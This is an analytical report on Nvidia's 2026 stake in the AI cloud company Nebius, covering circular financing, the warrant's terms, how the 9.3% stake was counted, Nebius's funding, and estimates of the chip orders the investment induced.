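# Nvidia's March 2026 stake in Nebius and the concern about circular financing

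## Nvidia, Nebius and the meaning of circular financing

On 11 March 2026 Nvidia, the leading designer of chips for artificial intelligence, agreed to invest $2 billion in Nebius Group, an Amsterdam company that buys Nvidia's chips and rents out their computing power. Nvidia bought prefunded warrants, which are rights to receive shares later for almost no further payment, according to Nebius's lawyers at Morgan Lewis (2026). Bloomberg's *Nvidia Invests $2 Billion in Nebius for New Data Center Deal* (2026) describes the investment as one of a series in which Nvidia funds companies that buy its chips. Critics call such deals circular financing because the supplier's money can come back to it as sales.

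Nvidia's main product is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, a chip that performs many calculations at once and so suits the training and running of AI models. The company also sells much of the other hardware in a server. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia invests $2B in AI cloud operator Nebius* (2026) reports that Nebius planned to install Nvidia's new Rubin GPUs together with its Vera general-purpose processors and its BlueField chips, which handle side jobs such as managing storage. Rubin runs inference (the work of answering requests with an already trained model) ten times more cost-efficiently than Blackwell, the best Nvidia line that Nebius then offered. Such rapid improvement attracts companies that rent out chips, but it also means they have to earn back the price of this year's chips before next year's push rents down.

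Nebius, like CoreWeave and Nscale, is what the industry calls a neocloud, a newer cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips. The category barely existed before late 2024, according to Capacity's *What is circular financing in AI infrastructure* (2026). A neocloud has to secure a site and a power supply, build or lease a data centre, and buy and connect the chips before it can deliver any computing. The rent arrives over the following years. Hyperscalers, the largest cloud operators such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, face the same sequence but can pay for much of it with profits from older businesses. Neoclouds need outside financing because they have no such profits.

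Hyperscalers are also among the neoclouds' biggest customers. Microsoft has committed to spend around $60 billion with CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale. According to Capacity, this is partly because Microsoft can book the contracts as operating expenses over their lifetime and keep the capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, here data centres and chips) off its own balance sheet. The neocloud, a much weaker company with far less cash, has to pay for the chips up front instead.

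### From Yandex to Nebius

Nebius began as Yandex N.V., the Dutch parent of Russia's dominant internet group. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Nasdaq suspended trading in its shares and the European Union sanctioned its co-founder, Arkady Volozh. Following two years of restructuring, Yandex N.V. sold its whole Russian business to local investors for $5.2 billion in July 2024, according to The Next Web's *NVIDIA invests $2 billion in Nebius* (2026). It kept a cloud business, the self-driving unit Avride, the education company TripleTen, and stakes in the data-labelling company Toloka and the database company ClickHouse. The remaining company took the name Nebius Group in August 2024 and resumed trading on Nasdaq that October, with Volozh, no longer under EU sanctions, as chief executive. Nvidia first invested two months later, when it joined a $700 million funding round and acquired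 about 0.5% of the company, a stake worth about $33 million.

Nebius published its unaudited 2025 results in February 2026, a month before the larger Nvidia deal. According to these results, the company was growing very fast, mostly on borrowed money.

| Nebius, $ million | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 91.5 | 529.8 |
| Loss from operations | 399.6 | 596.2 |
| Purchases of equipment and other long-lived assets | 807.5 | 4,066.0 |
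| Total assets at year end | 3,548.6 | 12,449.8 |
| Debt at year end | 6.1 | 4,127.7 |
| Deferred revenue at year end | 16.3 | 1,577.5 |

For every dollar of revenue in 2025, Nebius spent nearly eight on equipment and other long-lived assets. Convertible notes, a kind of debt that the holder can exchange for shares, brought in $4.16 billion during the year, and sales of shares another $1.15 billion. (Nebius did report a net profit of $101.7 million, but only because it marked up its stakes in other companies by $598.9 million.)

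Nebius's deferred revenue, which records what customers have paid or already owe for computing it has yet to deliver, grew from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion. Quartr's *Nebius Group (NBIS) Q4 2025 earnings summary* attributes most of the $834 million in cash that Nebius's operations generated in the last quarter of 2025 to upfront payments on long-term contracts. Nebius therefore receives money from some of its customers, as well as from Nvidia, before the machines are running.

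Those customers fall into two groups. The ordinary cloud customers are startups and enterprises that build AI products, which is how Nebius describes its market. The others are a few very large buyers, including Microsoft and Meta. Meta's contract is worth up to $27 billion, according to Capacity, or about fifty times Nebius's 2025 revenue. Contracts this large require a great deal of construction. In February 2026 Nebius planned capital expenditure of $16–20 billion for the year, against expected revenue of $3.0–3.4 billion, and had about 60% of the money in place, according to Quartr's summary.

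### What counts as circular financing

Circular financing is an arrangement in which a supplier funds or guarantees a customer that then buys the supplier's products. *Circular Financing Is Quietly Fueling the AI Boom* (Becher, 2025) applies the term whenever the supplier is also a major investor and the capital flows back to it. Capacity's definition is narrower and requires the customer to commit to multi-year purchases from the firm that funded it. The March 2026 deal clearly fits Becher's definition, but it fits Capacity's only if Nebius committed to such purchases from Nvidia.

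Central banks have also taken up the term. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, used it in its 2026 annual report for chipmakers and hyperscalers that take stakes in AI labs or neoclouds (The Next Web, 2026). According to Quartz's (2026) summary, the BIS said that such deals mix equity, debt and supply contracts, that the parties often disclose the terms poorly, and that borrowers may pledge the same asset more than once. The US Federal Reserve applied the term in November 2026 to chipmakers' guarantees paired with equity stakes, according to the Chinese-language report *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026).

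A supplier can support a customer in four main ways: with a loan, an equity stake, a guarantee or a promise to buy what the customer produces. People who argue about circular financing often don't distinguish between them, though each distributes the losses differently if the customer fails.

The loan is the oldest of these arrangements. In vendor financing, a seller lends the buyer the price of the goods or lets the buyer pay later. Fortune (2025) notes that many industries use it to some degree. Its bad reputation comes from the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, when equipment makers lent heavily to their customers. Jason Tassie, a growth strategist whom Becher interviewed, said of those sales that "the demand wasn't real, it was artificially created". If the buyer collapses, the seller loses the unpaid balance, minus whatever it can recover from the equipment or through its rank among the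 creditors.

When a supplier takes an equity stake in a customer, the customer has nothing to repay, so a poor year cannot make it default on the supplier's money. The customer's lenders are also safer than before, because shareholders absorb losses first. If the customer fails, the supplier will usually lose everything it invested, like the other shareholders, but no more than that. Nvidia's warrants in Nebius work this way, since they entitle Nvidia to shares and not to repayment.

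With a guarantee, the supplier pays no cash at the start. A bank lends to the customer, or a landlord leases it a data centre, because the supplier has promised to pay if the customer cannot. If the customer fails, the supplier pays up to the limit of the guarantee, and the bank or landlord bears only the loss above that limit. Outsiders can easily miss this exposure because the supplier may pay nothing for years and then owe everything at once.

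The capacity commitment, a promise to buy output, is the least familiar. Nvidia offers neoclouds a version that the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis (2026) calls a backstop. Nvidia guarantees the neocloud a minimum revenue on a block of GPUs and takes a share of whatever the neocloud earns above that level. The neocloud can still rent the GPUs to anyone else. If customers don't appear, Nvidia pays for computing that nobody else wanted at the price. But the commitment offers less protection if the neocloud itself fails. A neocloud that cannot keep its data centre running has no output to sell, so unless the contract provides otherwise, Nvidia would probably owe nothing and the neocloud's lenders and shareholders would take the loss.

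Nvidia uses more than one of these arrangements at a time. DW (2026) reports that Nvidia has invested in neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius and also buys cloud space from the neoclouds it backs.

### The loop in round numbers

In a hypothetical example, a chip supplier pays 10 for new shares in a neocloud, which spends the 10 on the supplier's chips. If the chips cost 4 to make, the supplier reports revenue of 10 and a gross profit of 6, and it holds a stake that it bought for 10. Its cash falls by only 4, because it got the 10 back when the neocloud bought the chips.

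The supplier has in effect swapped chips that cost it 4 to make for shares in a company that owns nothing else. If nobody ever rents the chips or buys them second-hand, the stake is worthless. The supplier then writes off 10 against its earlier profit of 6, leaving an overall loss of 4, which is what it spent making the chips. It can bear that loss, but investors saw the revenue of 10 and the profit of 6 first, and may have valued the supplier as though such sales would continue.

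Even this bleak version differs from round-tripping. The AI Now Institute's *Investigate Circular Spending Deals Across the AI Supply Chain* defines round-tripping, in a borrowed phrase, as sham trades without economic substance that aim to inflate reported results. Noah Smith, of the economics newsletter Noahpinion, gives the example of two startups that secretly agree to inflate each other's revenue, one of them by buying advertising space on the other's website. In the chip loop, real machines arrive at a real data centre, though whether they were worth making depends on customers outside the loop.

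If a drug company rents all the chips for 4 a year over four years, the neocloud takes in 16. After spending 1 a year on electricity and staff, it keeps 12, which covers the 10 it spent on chips and leaves 2. The supplier's stake is now backed by rent from an outside customer, and the neocloud can put that rent towards its next order without more money from the supplier. The supplier's original 10 covered the gap between when the neocloud had to pay for the chips and when the drug company paid to use them. The margin is fairly narrow. At a rent of 3 a year, the neocloud keeps only 8, and its shareholders, including the supplier, are short by 2.

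The drug company changes the economics because its money comes from selling drugs, whereas a tenant that depends on the supplier's own investments would not. For example, Nvidia put $30 billion into a funding round of the AI lab OpenAI. If a lab in that position rents from a neocloud that Nvidia also funds, the financing is still circular, with one more company involved. Microsoft and Meta look much more like the drug company, since they have large businesses outside AI. Capacity makes a related point about credit. A handful of companies may rent a neocloud's chips, back its loans and own its shares, so the usual checks on a borrower are less informative than they seem. The identity of Nebius's tenants therefore matters at least as much as the size of its contracts.

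Defenders of these deals start with the outside tenant. They argue that AI data centres are extremely expensive and the best chips are hard to get, so a supplier that pairs finance with long-term orders is simply locking in supply during a shortage. That may well be right, but it leaves open what difference the supplier's money made. If a bank would have lent the invented neocloud its 10 on the same day, the chip order would have gone ahead without the supplier's money. If the neocloud would have needed another year to raise the 10, the supplier brought the order forward by a year. The supplier created the order only if nobody else would ever have provided the money. The supplier's revenue from the order would look the same in all three cases.

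Nebius had reasons to buy chips before Nvidia's $2 billion arrived. On the February 2026 earnings call, Volozh told investors that the company had sold out its capacity in the third and fourth quarters of 2025 and again in the first quarter of 2026 (Nebius, 2026). This is the chief executive's own account, but customers' upfront payments lend it some support. However, Nebius had yet to find about 40% of the money for its 2026 building plan. SemiAnalysis judges that chip production had become the main limit on AI computing by early 2026. If so, another buyer might have taken any GPU that Nebius could not afford, leaving Nvidia's total sales unchanged.

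The European Central Bank (ECB) wrote in the foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, that circular financing makes "intrinsic demand hard to gauge". For the Nebius stake, the question is whether Nvidia's money created demand for its chips or sped up demand that already existed.

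## What Nvidia bought in March 2026

Nvidia paid $2 billion for a warrant for 21,065,936 of Nebius' Class A shares, the class that trades on Nasdaq. The main public record of the terms is Nebius' *Form 6-K* (2026), a report that foreign companies listed in the United States file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Nebius attached the two companies' joint statement from the same day. Together, the documents give a fair idea of what Nvidia could ask of Nebius in return, particularly whether Nebius had to order any chips.

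### The warrant and its price

An ordinary warrant is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed now. The holder pays a small sum for the right, and pays the fixed price only if the share is then worth more. The holder of a prefunded warrant pays almost everything at the start. Nvidia has $0.0001 per share left to pay, or about $2,107 for all 21 million shares.

Because Nvidia prepaid, it could lose much more than it would with an ordinary warrant. Neither document states a price per share, but $2 billion for 21,065,936 shares works out to $94.94 each. If Nebius's shares fell to $60, the holder of an ordinary warrant to buy at $94.94 would not exercise it and would lose only the small sum paid for it. Nvidia's warrant would be worth about $60 a share, a loss of roughly $740 million. If the shares rose, Nvidia would gain as much as any shareholder with the same number of shares. The warrant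 has no fixed expiry date and lasts until Nvidia has exercised all of it.

Nebius's accounts already treat the warrant much like shares. Nebius (2026) reported $2 billion in cash from prefunded warrants in the first quarter of 2026, and its paid-in capital rose by about the same amount. The company also seems to count the warrant when it calculates profit per share. Its average share count for the quarter was 258.3 million, although only 253.9 million shares were outstanding at the end of March. The difference is about what 21 million extra shares would add to the average if Nebius counted them from 11 March.

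The warrant differs from ordinary shares mostly in its legal treatment. It normally carries no vote until the holder exercises it, while large blocks of voting shares can trigger disclosure requirements or need a regulator's approval. A buyer can therefore take on the financial exposure first and become a large shareholder later. Neither company explained why it chose this structure. It made little difference to Nebius because, as The Next Web points out, the cash arrived at once and only the issue of shares had to wait. When Nvidia exercises the warrant, Nebius can issue new shares or hand over some of the 68.1 million Class A shares it held in treasury at the end of March. Either way, the other shareholders will own a smaller fraction of the company.

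Nvidia paid $94.94 a share, close to the market price. Bloomberg reported Nebius shares up 15% at $110.82 on the morning of the announcement, which implies a previous close of about $96.40. Nvidia therefore paid about 1.5% less than the market price, which saved it roughly $30 million on the whole purchase. This discount looks small, because investors usually expect some discount on unregistered securities that they cannot sell for months. There is no sign that Nvidia subsidized a customer by paying far above the market price.

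Nebius might not have been able to raise the same sum elsewhere on the same terms. Its market value was roughly $24 billion the day before, and selling $2 billion of shares to ordinary investors would probably have pushed the price down, perhaps by much more than 1.5%.

### Five gigawatts and early access to chips

According to the joint statement, the partnership enables Nebius to deploy more than 5 gigawatts of Nvidia systems by the end of 2030. The industry measures data centres by the electricity they can draw, and Bloomberg estimates that 5 gigawatts would supply about 3.8 million homes. Nebius had recently won approval to start building a 1.2-gigawatt site near Independence, Missouri, according to The Next Web, and in May it announced land and up to 1.2 gigawatts of power in Pennsylvania. Fully built, the two sites would provide a little under half of the planned 5 gigawatts.

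Apart from the money, Nvidia is mostly contributing engineering help. It will give Nebius early samples of new hardware, help get the machines running for the first time, and review the designs of Nebius's data centres. The companies will also jointly develop software for inference and AI agents. Nebius will be an early adopter of several generations of Nvidia equipment, including Rubin, and will use Nvidia's tools to monitor the health of its GPUs.

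This help could be worth a lot to a company that rents out chips. A neocloud that gets Rubin working months before its rivals can charge more for it until they catch up, and a failed GPU earns nothing until someone notices and replaces it. But the statement gives no number of chips, no prices and no delivery dates before the end of 2030, and Nvidia does not promise Nebius a fixed share of its output. Early samples and technical support help Nebius install new chips quickly, but it still has to compete with other buyers for them.

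### Whether Nebius has to buy from Nvidia

Capacity's narrower definition of circular financing requires a commitment to multi-year purchases, and neither the filing nor the joint statement contains one. Nebius writes only that it intends to use the money to develop its cloud and build new data centres on undeveloped sites. This stated intention does not mention chips, and it leaves Nebius free to change its plans.

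Later that month, when it sold $4.3 billion of convertible notes, Nebius (2026) was more explicit, listing "the procurement of key components (including GPUs)" among the uses. Nvidia's money could also pay for GPUs, since developing a cloud is a broad enough purpose to include them. Even if all of it went into land and buildings, Nebius would have $2 billion more of its other funds to spend on chips.

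The 5 gigawatts also appears to be a goal. Nvidia promises to support early adoption of its technology so that Nebius can deploy that much, but Nebius does not promise to order it. In the same statement, Nebius lists its capacity expansion plans among its forward-looking statements and warns that actual results may differ materially. The Next Web compared the deal with Nvidia's investment in CoreWeave, which it described as "also tied to a multi-gigawatt deployment commitment", but "commitment" is too strong a word for what Nvidia and Nebius announced.

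The public documents don't rule out a requirement that Nebius buy Nvidia's chips. Nebius attached the joint statement to its filing but not the securities purchase agreement it signed with Nvidia. Such a requirement could be in that agreement or in a separate supply contract. Still, an order for anything like 5 gigawatts of systems would far exceed Nebius's revenue, and it would be odd for a listed company to leave that out when describing the investment to its shareholders. More likely, Nebius orders chips separately as each new generation arrives and as it finds the money.

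Even without a binding order, Nvidia can reasonably expect Nebius to keep buying its hardware, because Nebius already runs on it and has announced plans for several more generations. The documents don't state whether Nebius may also install other companies' chips, but a neocloud that has designed its data centres with Nvidia's engineers and built its software on Nvidia's would find it expensive to switch.

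### Control and resale

Nvidia appears to have gained little formal power over Nebius. The documents mention no board seat, no right to send an observer to board meetings and no veto over Nebius's decisions. Nebius had 33.5 million Class B shares outstanding at the end of March, each with ten votes against one for a Class A share, so Nvidia would hold just under 4% of the votes even after exercising the warrant. The partnership does include regular business and technical reviews, which probably give Nvidia a closer view of Nebius's plans than most shareholders get.

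For six months from 11 March, Nvidia could not sell or pledge the warrant or its shares without Nebius's written consent. Nebius has not registered either with the SEC, so even after the six months Nvidia can sell them in the United States only if Nebius registers them or a legal exemption applies. Large investors often get the company to promise to register their shares on request. The filing does not mention such a promise, but the purchase agreement might contain one.

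### The 9.3% stake disclosed in July

An SEC filing on Monday 20 July 2026 showed Nvidia with 22,256,412 Nebius shares, or 9.3% of the company. The Moscow Times' *Nvidia Reveals 9.3% Stake* (2026) said that Nvidia "owns" these shares and that the disclosure highlighted its deepening commitment to Nebius. Nebius shares rose 19% the next day, and the headline of Insider Monkey's *Nebius (NBIS) Soars on Nvidia 9.3% Stake* linked the rise to the filing. Reports in March had put the stake at 8.3%, so a reader could easily conclude that Nvidia had since bought another 1% of the company.

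Nvidia had bought nothing new. Subtracting the warrant's 21,065,936 shares from the July total leaves 1,190,476, the same number that 13foresight, a site that tracks investors' filings, lists for Nvidia on 31 March 2026. These shares came from the December 2024 funding round. HoldingsIntel's *Position history for NVIDIA CORP's holdings in YANDEX N V* shows the position first appearing in the last quarter of 2024 and staying the same size through the end of 2025. The news report *Nvidia discloses 9.3% stake in neocloud computing firm Nebius* (2026) explained that the total included shares from the March warrant and that Nvidia could not exercise it before 11 September.

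That date probably explains why the filing came in July. Under SEC rules, an investor has to report when it passes 5% of a class of a listed company's voting shares, counting any shares it has the right to acquire within 60 days. The sixtieth day before 11 September was 13 July, and investors then have five business days to file, which made the deadline 20 July. On this reading, Nvidia filed because the warrant was within 60 days of becoming exercisable, not because it had made a decision about Nebius that month. In March Nebius had described the warrant as exercisable at any time "subject to certain conditions", and a six-month wait was presumably one of them.

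The percentage changes mostly because different shares are counted in the total. The results below use Nebius's share counts for 31 March 2026.

| Nvidia's shares | Total used for comparison | Nvidia's stake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warrant only, 21.07 million | All Class A and Class B shares, 253.90 million | 8.3% |
| Warrant and older shares, 22.26 million | All Class A and Class B shares, 253.90 million | 8.8% |
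| Warrant and older shares, 22.26 million | Class A shares plus the warrant's shares, 241.47 million | 9.2% |
| Warrant and older shares, 22.26 million | Class A and Class B shares plus the warrant's shares, 274.96 million | 8.1% |

The March figure of 8.3% matches the first row, which leaves the older shares out of the stake and the warrant's shares out of the total. Adding the older shares brings the stake only to 8.8%. Excluding Class B shares from the total, because SEC ownership filings measure each class separately, raises it to 9.2%. Nvidia probably used a slightly earlier count with one to three million fewer Class A shares, which would explain the remaining tenth of a point. Of these figures, 8.1% best shows how much of Nebius Nvidia would own after exercising the warrant.

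The stake looks far too small on a different SEC form, the 13F, which large investors file quarterly to list their holdings. It covers exchange-traded shares and leaves out private warrants like this one. As TechSpot noted, Nvidia's 13F for 30 June 2026 therefore listed only the 1.19 million older Nebius shares, worth $329 million. That value implies a share price of about $276, at which the full position would have been worth around $6.2 billion. At the 21 July closing price of $216.92, the 22,256,412 shares were worth about $4.8 billion.

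The 13F could also mislead readers in the opposite direction, by suggesting a large new investment. When Nvidia exercises the whole warrant, 21 million Nebius shares will appear in the filing at once, but Nvidia will pay only the remaining $2,107 of their price at that point.

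## How the stake could turn into chip orders

Nebius received Nvidia's $2 billion in cash in March 2026, with no publicly disclosed obligation to spend it on chips. Nebius was also getting money from note buyers, shareholders and customers, so an outsider cannot trace Nvidia's dollars to particular GPUs. But Nebius's other spending and funding that year give a fair idea of how many chips it would not have bought without Nvidia's investment.

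### What Nebius spent in 2026

Nebius raised its capital expenditure plan twice during the year. In February it planned to spend $16–20 billion. In May it raised the range to $20–25 billion, which Volozh attributed to demand above its available capacity and to sites due to open in 2027, according to Oninvest (2026). By November the figure was $27 billion, as the Russian trade site ServerNews reported in *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд* (2026).

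Nebius actually spent about $2.5 billion in the first quarter, $5.7 billion in the second and $7.3 billion in the third. Its nine-month total was $15.4 billion, against revenue of just under $2 billion, so it was still spending nearly eight dollars for each dollar of revenue. It would have to spend another $11.6 billion in the last quarter to reach $27 billion. Quartr's *Nebius (NBIS) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) describes the second-quarter spending as mainly for GPUs and data centre expansion.

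If Nvidia receives about 60 cents of each dollar, an assumption discussed below, Nebius would pay it roughly $16 billion in 2026, eight times the $2 billion Nvidia invested. Even if Nebius spent all of that $2 billion on Nvidia chips, money from other sources would have paid for seven-eighths of its purchases from Nvidia that year.

### Where the money came from

Nebius's largest source of funding was advance payments from customers, which it expected to total $10 billion in 2026, according to ServerNews. It also raised or arranged about $19 billion from investors and lenders.

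| Source of funds, 2026 | $ billion | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia's prefunded warrant, March | 2.0 | 7% |
| Convertible notes, March | 4.3 | 15% |
| Sales of treasury shares, April to June | 2.9 | 10% |
| Loan against GPUs, July | 0.8 | 3% |
| Convertible notes, August | 5.8 | 20% |
| Secured facility through Citi, October | 3.5 | 12% |
| Customer prepayments, company estimate for the year | 10.0 | 34% |
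| Total | 29.2 | |

The total is approximate because it leaves out the cash Nebius already had in January and counts the whole Citi facility, which EconoTimes' *Nebius Secures Access to $3.5 Billion Citi Financing Facility* (2026) describes as money Nebius can draw on. For treasury share sales, it uses the whole second-quarter inflow from financing, which StorageNewsletter's *Nebius* (2026) attributes to those sales.

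Nvidia's share of the money Nebius raised looks larger over a shorter period. In the first quarter Nebius raised about $6.3 billion, almost all of it from Nvidia and the March notes, so Nvidia supplied nearly a third. Its share was 22% for the first half, when Nebius raised $9.16 billion in total, according to Pulse 2.0. Nvidia's money was important to Nebius in March, but became less so as Nebius raised more from other sources.

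The prepayments also explain how Nebius can report healthy cash flow despite its large construction bills. In the second quarter its operations generated $2.25 billion in cash, although it made a net loss. The Energy Mag traces about $1.2 billion of this to deferred revenue. Another $1.19 billion came from a fall in unpaid customer bills. Without these two items, which total slightly more than $2.25 billion, Nebius's operations would have used a little cash.

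Borrowing has become expensive enough to affect Nebius's profits. The company made an operating profit of $50.4 million in the third quarter but owed $112.5 million in interest, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *股价跳水！Nebius(NBIS.US)全年营收指引不及预期* (2026).

### How $2 billion can support a larger order

Lenders rarely finance a whole project. If a data centre costs $1 billion and a bank lends $700 million, the owners have to provide the other $300 million as equity. The equity takes the first losses, so the project can lose 30% of its value before the bank loses anything. In this example, each dollar of equity supports $3.33 of spending. Through this leverage, an investor can enable much more spending than it pays for.

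Equity also has to arrive early, before Nebius can borrow against running GPUs. In July, Nebius borrowed $775 million against GPUs that were already running and payments that customers had contracted to make, at 2.5 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight dollar loans (Stanciuc, *Nebius raised $775 million by borrowing against its GPUs*, 2026). It could not have bought those GPUs with such a loan, because it had nothing running to offer as security at that stage. It needed equity, notes or customers' deposits to buy them.

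Induced orders are chip purchases that would not have happened without the supplier's financial support. A simple formula gives their size:

Induced orders = (investment ÷ equity share that lenders require) × share of project cost paid to Nvidia × share of projects that would otherwise not have been funded

The $2 billion stake would lead to $4 billion in additional chip orders ($2 billion ÷ 0.3 × 0.6) if lenders want 30% equity, Nvidia receives 60% of each project's cost, and nobody else would have funded any of the projects. If only a quarter of the projects depended on Nvidia's money, the figure would fall to $1 billion.

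The 30% is an assumption, but Nebius's funding suggests a similar share. Of the roughly $19 billion that it raised or arranged from investors and lenders in 2026, $4.9 billion, or about 25%, was equity. Convertible notes make this share less certain, since their holders may become shareholders. If customer prepayments count as funding too, equity was 17% of the total, and each dollar of it supported about six dollars of spending.

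The best evidence for the 60% figure comes from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. He told analysts in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data centre cost $50–60 billion, of which Nvidia received about $35 billion, or 58–70%.

| Equity share | Share paid to Nvidia | Share otherwise unfunded | Induced orders, $ billion | Share of Nvidia's fiscal 2026 revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 60% | 100% | 4.0 | 1.9% |
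| 30% | 60% | 25% | 1.0 | 0.5% |
| 17% | 60% | 100% | 7.1 | 3.3% |
| 17% | 60% | 25% | 1.8 | 0.8% |

Nvidia's revenue was $215.9 billion in fiscal 2026, which ended in January 2026, so $4 billion is about a week of sales and $1 billion is less than two days. Sales were rising quickly and reached $68.1 billion in the last quarter of that year. At that pace, $4 billion would be about 1.5% of annual revenue. The Nebius stake is too small to prop up demand for Nvidia's chips on any of these assumptions, although Nvidia has also supported many other customers.

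These figures probably still overstate the effect on Nvidia, because the formula counts Nebius's orders and not Nvidia's total sales. In a chip shortage, Nebius's extra orders would mostly have displaced other buyers' orders, so Nvidia would have gained little extra revenue that year. It would have gained a stronger Nebius and perhaps a wider choice of customers.

### The cost of 5 gigawatts

The 5 gigawatts in the March announcement would cost far more than $2 billion. Nebius expects to spend $40–45 billion in 2027 and to add more than 1 gigawatt of computing capacity that year, according to the Chinese site 东方财富网's *Nebius第三季度客户预付款覆盖相关资本开支逾100%* (2026). About $40 billion per gigawatt seems a reasonable estimate, though it is uncertain because some of the spending will be for sites that open later.

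Two other Nebius figures give almost the same number. ServerNews reports that customers who signed in the third quarter of 2026 agreed to pay more than $25 million a year per megawatt, and that Nebius expected revenue from comparable contracts to cover its investment in 19 months. At $25 million a year, that implies an investment of just under $40 million per megawatt, or $40 billion per gigawatt.

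At that price, 5 gigawatts would cost $200 billion, and Nvidia would receive $120 billion if its share is 60%. By Huang's figures, the build would cost $250–300 billion and Nvidia would receive about $175 billion. Nvidia's investment is 1% of the $200 billion estimate. It would pay for about 50 megawatts by itself, or roughly 170 megawatts with the borrowing in the first example. The remaining 97% or so of the 5 gigawatts would depend on money that Nebius had not yet found in March.

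Nebius often quotes a different measure, contracted power, which is the electricity it has arranged to receive. By November it had contracts for 4 gigawatts and aimed for 5 by the end of the year. A power contract can precede the chips by years, so reaching that target would not mean Nebius had bought 5 gigawatts of Nvidia systems.

### Whether Nebius needed Nvidia's money

The last factor in the formula matters most and is the hardest to measure, because nobody can observe what Nebius would have done without Nvidia's investment. Nebius's other financings are the best available evidence.

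Nebius could already raise billions before Nvidia's large investment. In September 2025 it sold $2.75 billion of convertible notes and $1 billion of new shares, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on Nebius Group's Upsized 144A Offering of US$2.75 Billion* (2025). That November, Nebius (2025) announced a programme to sell up to 25 million shares on the open market whenever it needed capital. At the $94.94 that Nvidia paid in March, 25 million shares would have brought in about $2.4 billion. Nebius's share sales in all of 2025 came to only $1.15 billion, so most of the programme was probably still available. Nebius therefore had an alternative to Nvidia's money, though selling that many shares on the market would have taken time and might have lowered their price.

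In February, Nebius still lacked about 40% of the money for its 2026 plan, or $6.4–8 billion. Nvidia invested $2 billion on 11 March. On 17 March Nebius (2026) offered $3.75 billion of convertible notes, and it increased the sale to $4 billion the next day. The sale closed on 20 March at about $4.3 billion, after the initial purchaser exercised in full its option to buy more notes. Nebius had raised about $6.3 billion in nine days, slightly less than the $6.4 billion it needed for the lower end of its plan.

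Nvidia's backing may have helped the note sale succeed. Nvidia knows its customers' businesses unusually well, and a lender who sees it invest $2 billion may conclude that Nebius will get its chips on time and find customers to rent them. Nebius's stock also rose 15% on the morning of the announcement, adding roughly $3.6 billion to its market value, more than Nvidia had invested. At the higher price, Nebius could raise the same amount of money by selling fewer shares.

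The interest rates on Nebius's convertible notes give no sign that Nvidia's investment made borrowing much cheaper, though the investment may have helped Nebius borrow more. In September 2025 Nebius agreed to pay annual interest of 1.00% on five-year notes and 2.75% on seven-year notes. In March 2026, days after Nvidia invested, it agreed to pay 1.25% and 2.625%. If Nvidia's backing had greatly reassured lenders, both rates should have fallen. This comparison is rough, since buyers also care about the price at which the notes convert into shares, and general interest rates may have moved.

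Nebius had also signed a very large contract shortly before each of the two sales. Microsoft's came in September 2025 and Meta's on 16 March 2026, one day before Nebius offered the notes. *Nebius plans $3.75 billion convertible notes offering following Meta and Nvidia milestones* (Miller, 2026) mentions both the Meta contract and the Nvidia investment as background to the March offer. The Microsoft contract was enough for Nebius to raise money in September without a new investment from Nvidia, so the Meta contract might well have been enough in March.

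Nebius also raised about $2.9 billion by selling treasury shares between April and June, more than Nvidia had invested. In August it sold $5.75 billion of notes, including an extra $750 million that the initial purchasers took up after strong demand, according to Loyens & Loeff, a law firm that advised them. Nebius intended to use some of the proceeds to buy GPUs. These sales came after Nvidia's investment, so they can't prove that Nebius would have managed without it, but they show that investors were willing to supply several times as much as Nvidia had.

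A shortage of cash did not limit what Nebius paid for in the first half of the year. It spent $8.13 billion on equipment and other long-lived assets and still had $8.04 billion of cash at the end of June. If Nvidia had never invested and everything else had stayed the same, Nebius could have bought the same equipment and finished June with about $6 billion. Nvidia's money may still have given the managers more confidence, since a company needs cash in hand before it signs large orders for later delivery.

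A critic could reply that Nebius raised its spending plan by $4–5 billion in May, only two months after Nvidia's investment. Nebius also had more potential business than it could serve. Its available capacity limited the size of the first contract Meta signed, in November 2025, according to Volozh's shareholder letter, which TechInformed quotes. A company in that position can turn any new money into chips fairly directly. If Nvidia's investment caused the whole increase in the plan, and 60% of that increase went to Nvidia, the induced orders would be $2.4–3 billion. That is between the formula's first two results and still less than 1.5% of Nvidia's fiscal 2026 revenue.

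A quarter looks closer to the truth than the whole, and even that may be too high for 2026. Nvidia's money probably let Nebius order chips somewhat earlier and in larger quantities, but other investors were also willing to fund Nebius at the time.

New equity could matter more in 2027. Nebius expects customer prepayments and loans against contracts with financially strong customers to cover 75–85% of that year's $40–45 billion of spending, according to 东方财富网. That leaves $6–11 billion to raise from other sources. ServerNews includes Nebius's own cash in the 75–85%, which would make the position weaker. The share price fell to $107.13 on 16 November, about 31% below its level before the third-quarter results, as Phillips reported in *Nebius Plans to Spend More Than $3 for Every $1 of Revenue* (2026). Raising $2 billion at that price would take almost 19 million shares, compared with about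 7 million at the end-of-June price. A second Nvidia investment of the same size in those conditions might lead to more chip orders than the first.

### What Microsoft and Meta agreed to pay

Defenders of the Nebius deal can point to Microsoft and Meta as outside customers, with contracts many times larger than Nvidia's investment.

| Contract | Value | Term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft, September 2025 | $17.4 billion, or up to $19.4 billion if it takes extra capacity | Through 2031 |
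| Meta, November 2025 | About $3 billion | Five years |
| Meta, March 2026 | $12 billion of dedicated capacity, plus up to $15 billion of capacity that Nebius has not sold to others | Five years |

Meta's second contract with Nebius has a headline value of $27 billion, but Meta may pay as little as $12 billion. Nebius plans to offer some of its new clusters to other customers, and Meta has promised to buy whatever is left over, up to $15 billion. This guarantee makes it much easier for Nebius to borrow for construction. Meta, not Nvidia, bears the risk of weak demand for these clusters.

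Nebius still needs financing despite these contracts, because most of the money arrives after it has bought the chips. At the end of March 2026, Nebius had $33.6 billion of remaining performance obligations, which is contracted revenue it had not yet earned. It expected to earn only 29% of this, about $9.7 billion, within two years, according to 24/7 Wall St. Its planned spending for 2026 alone was nearly three times that amount.

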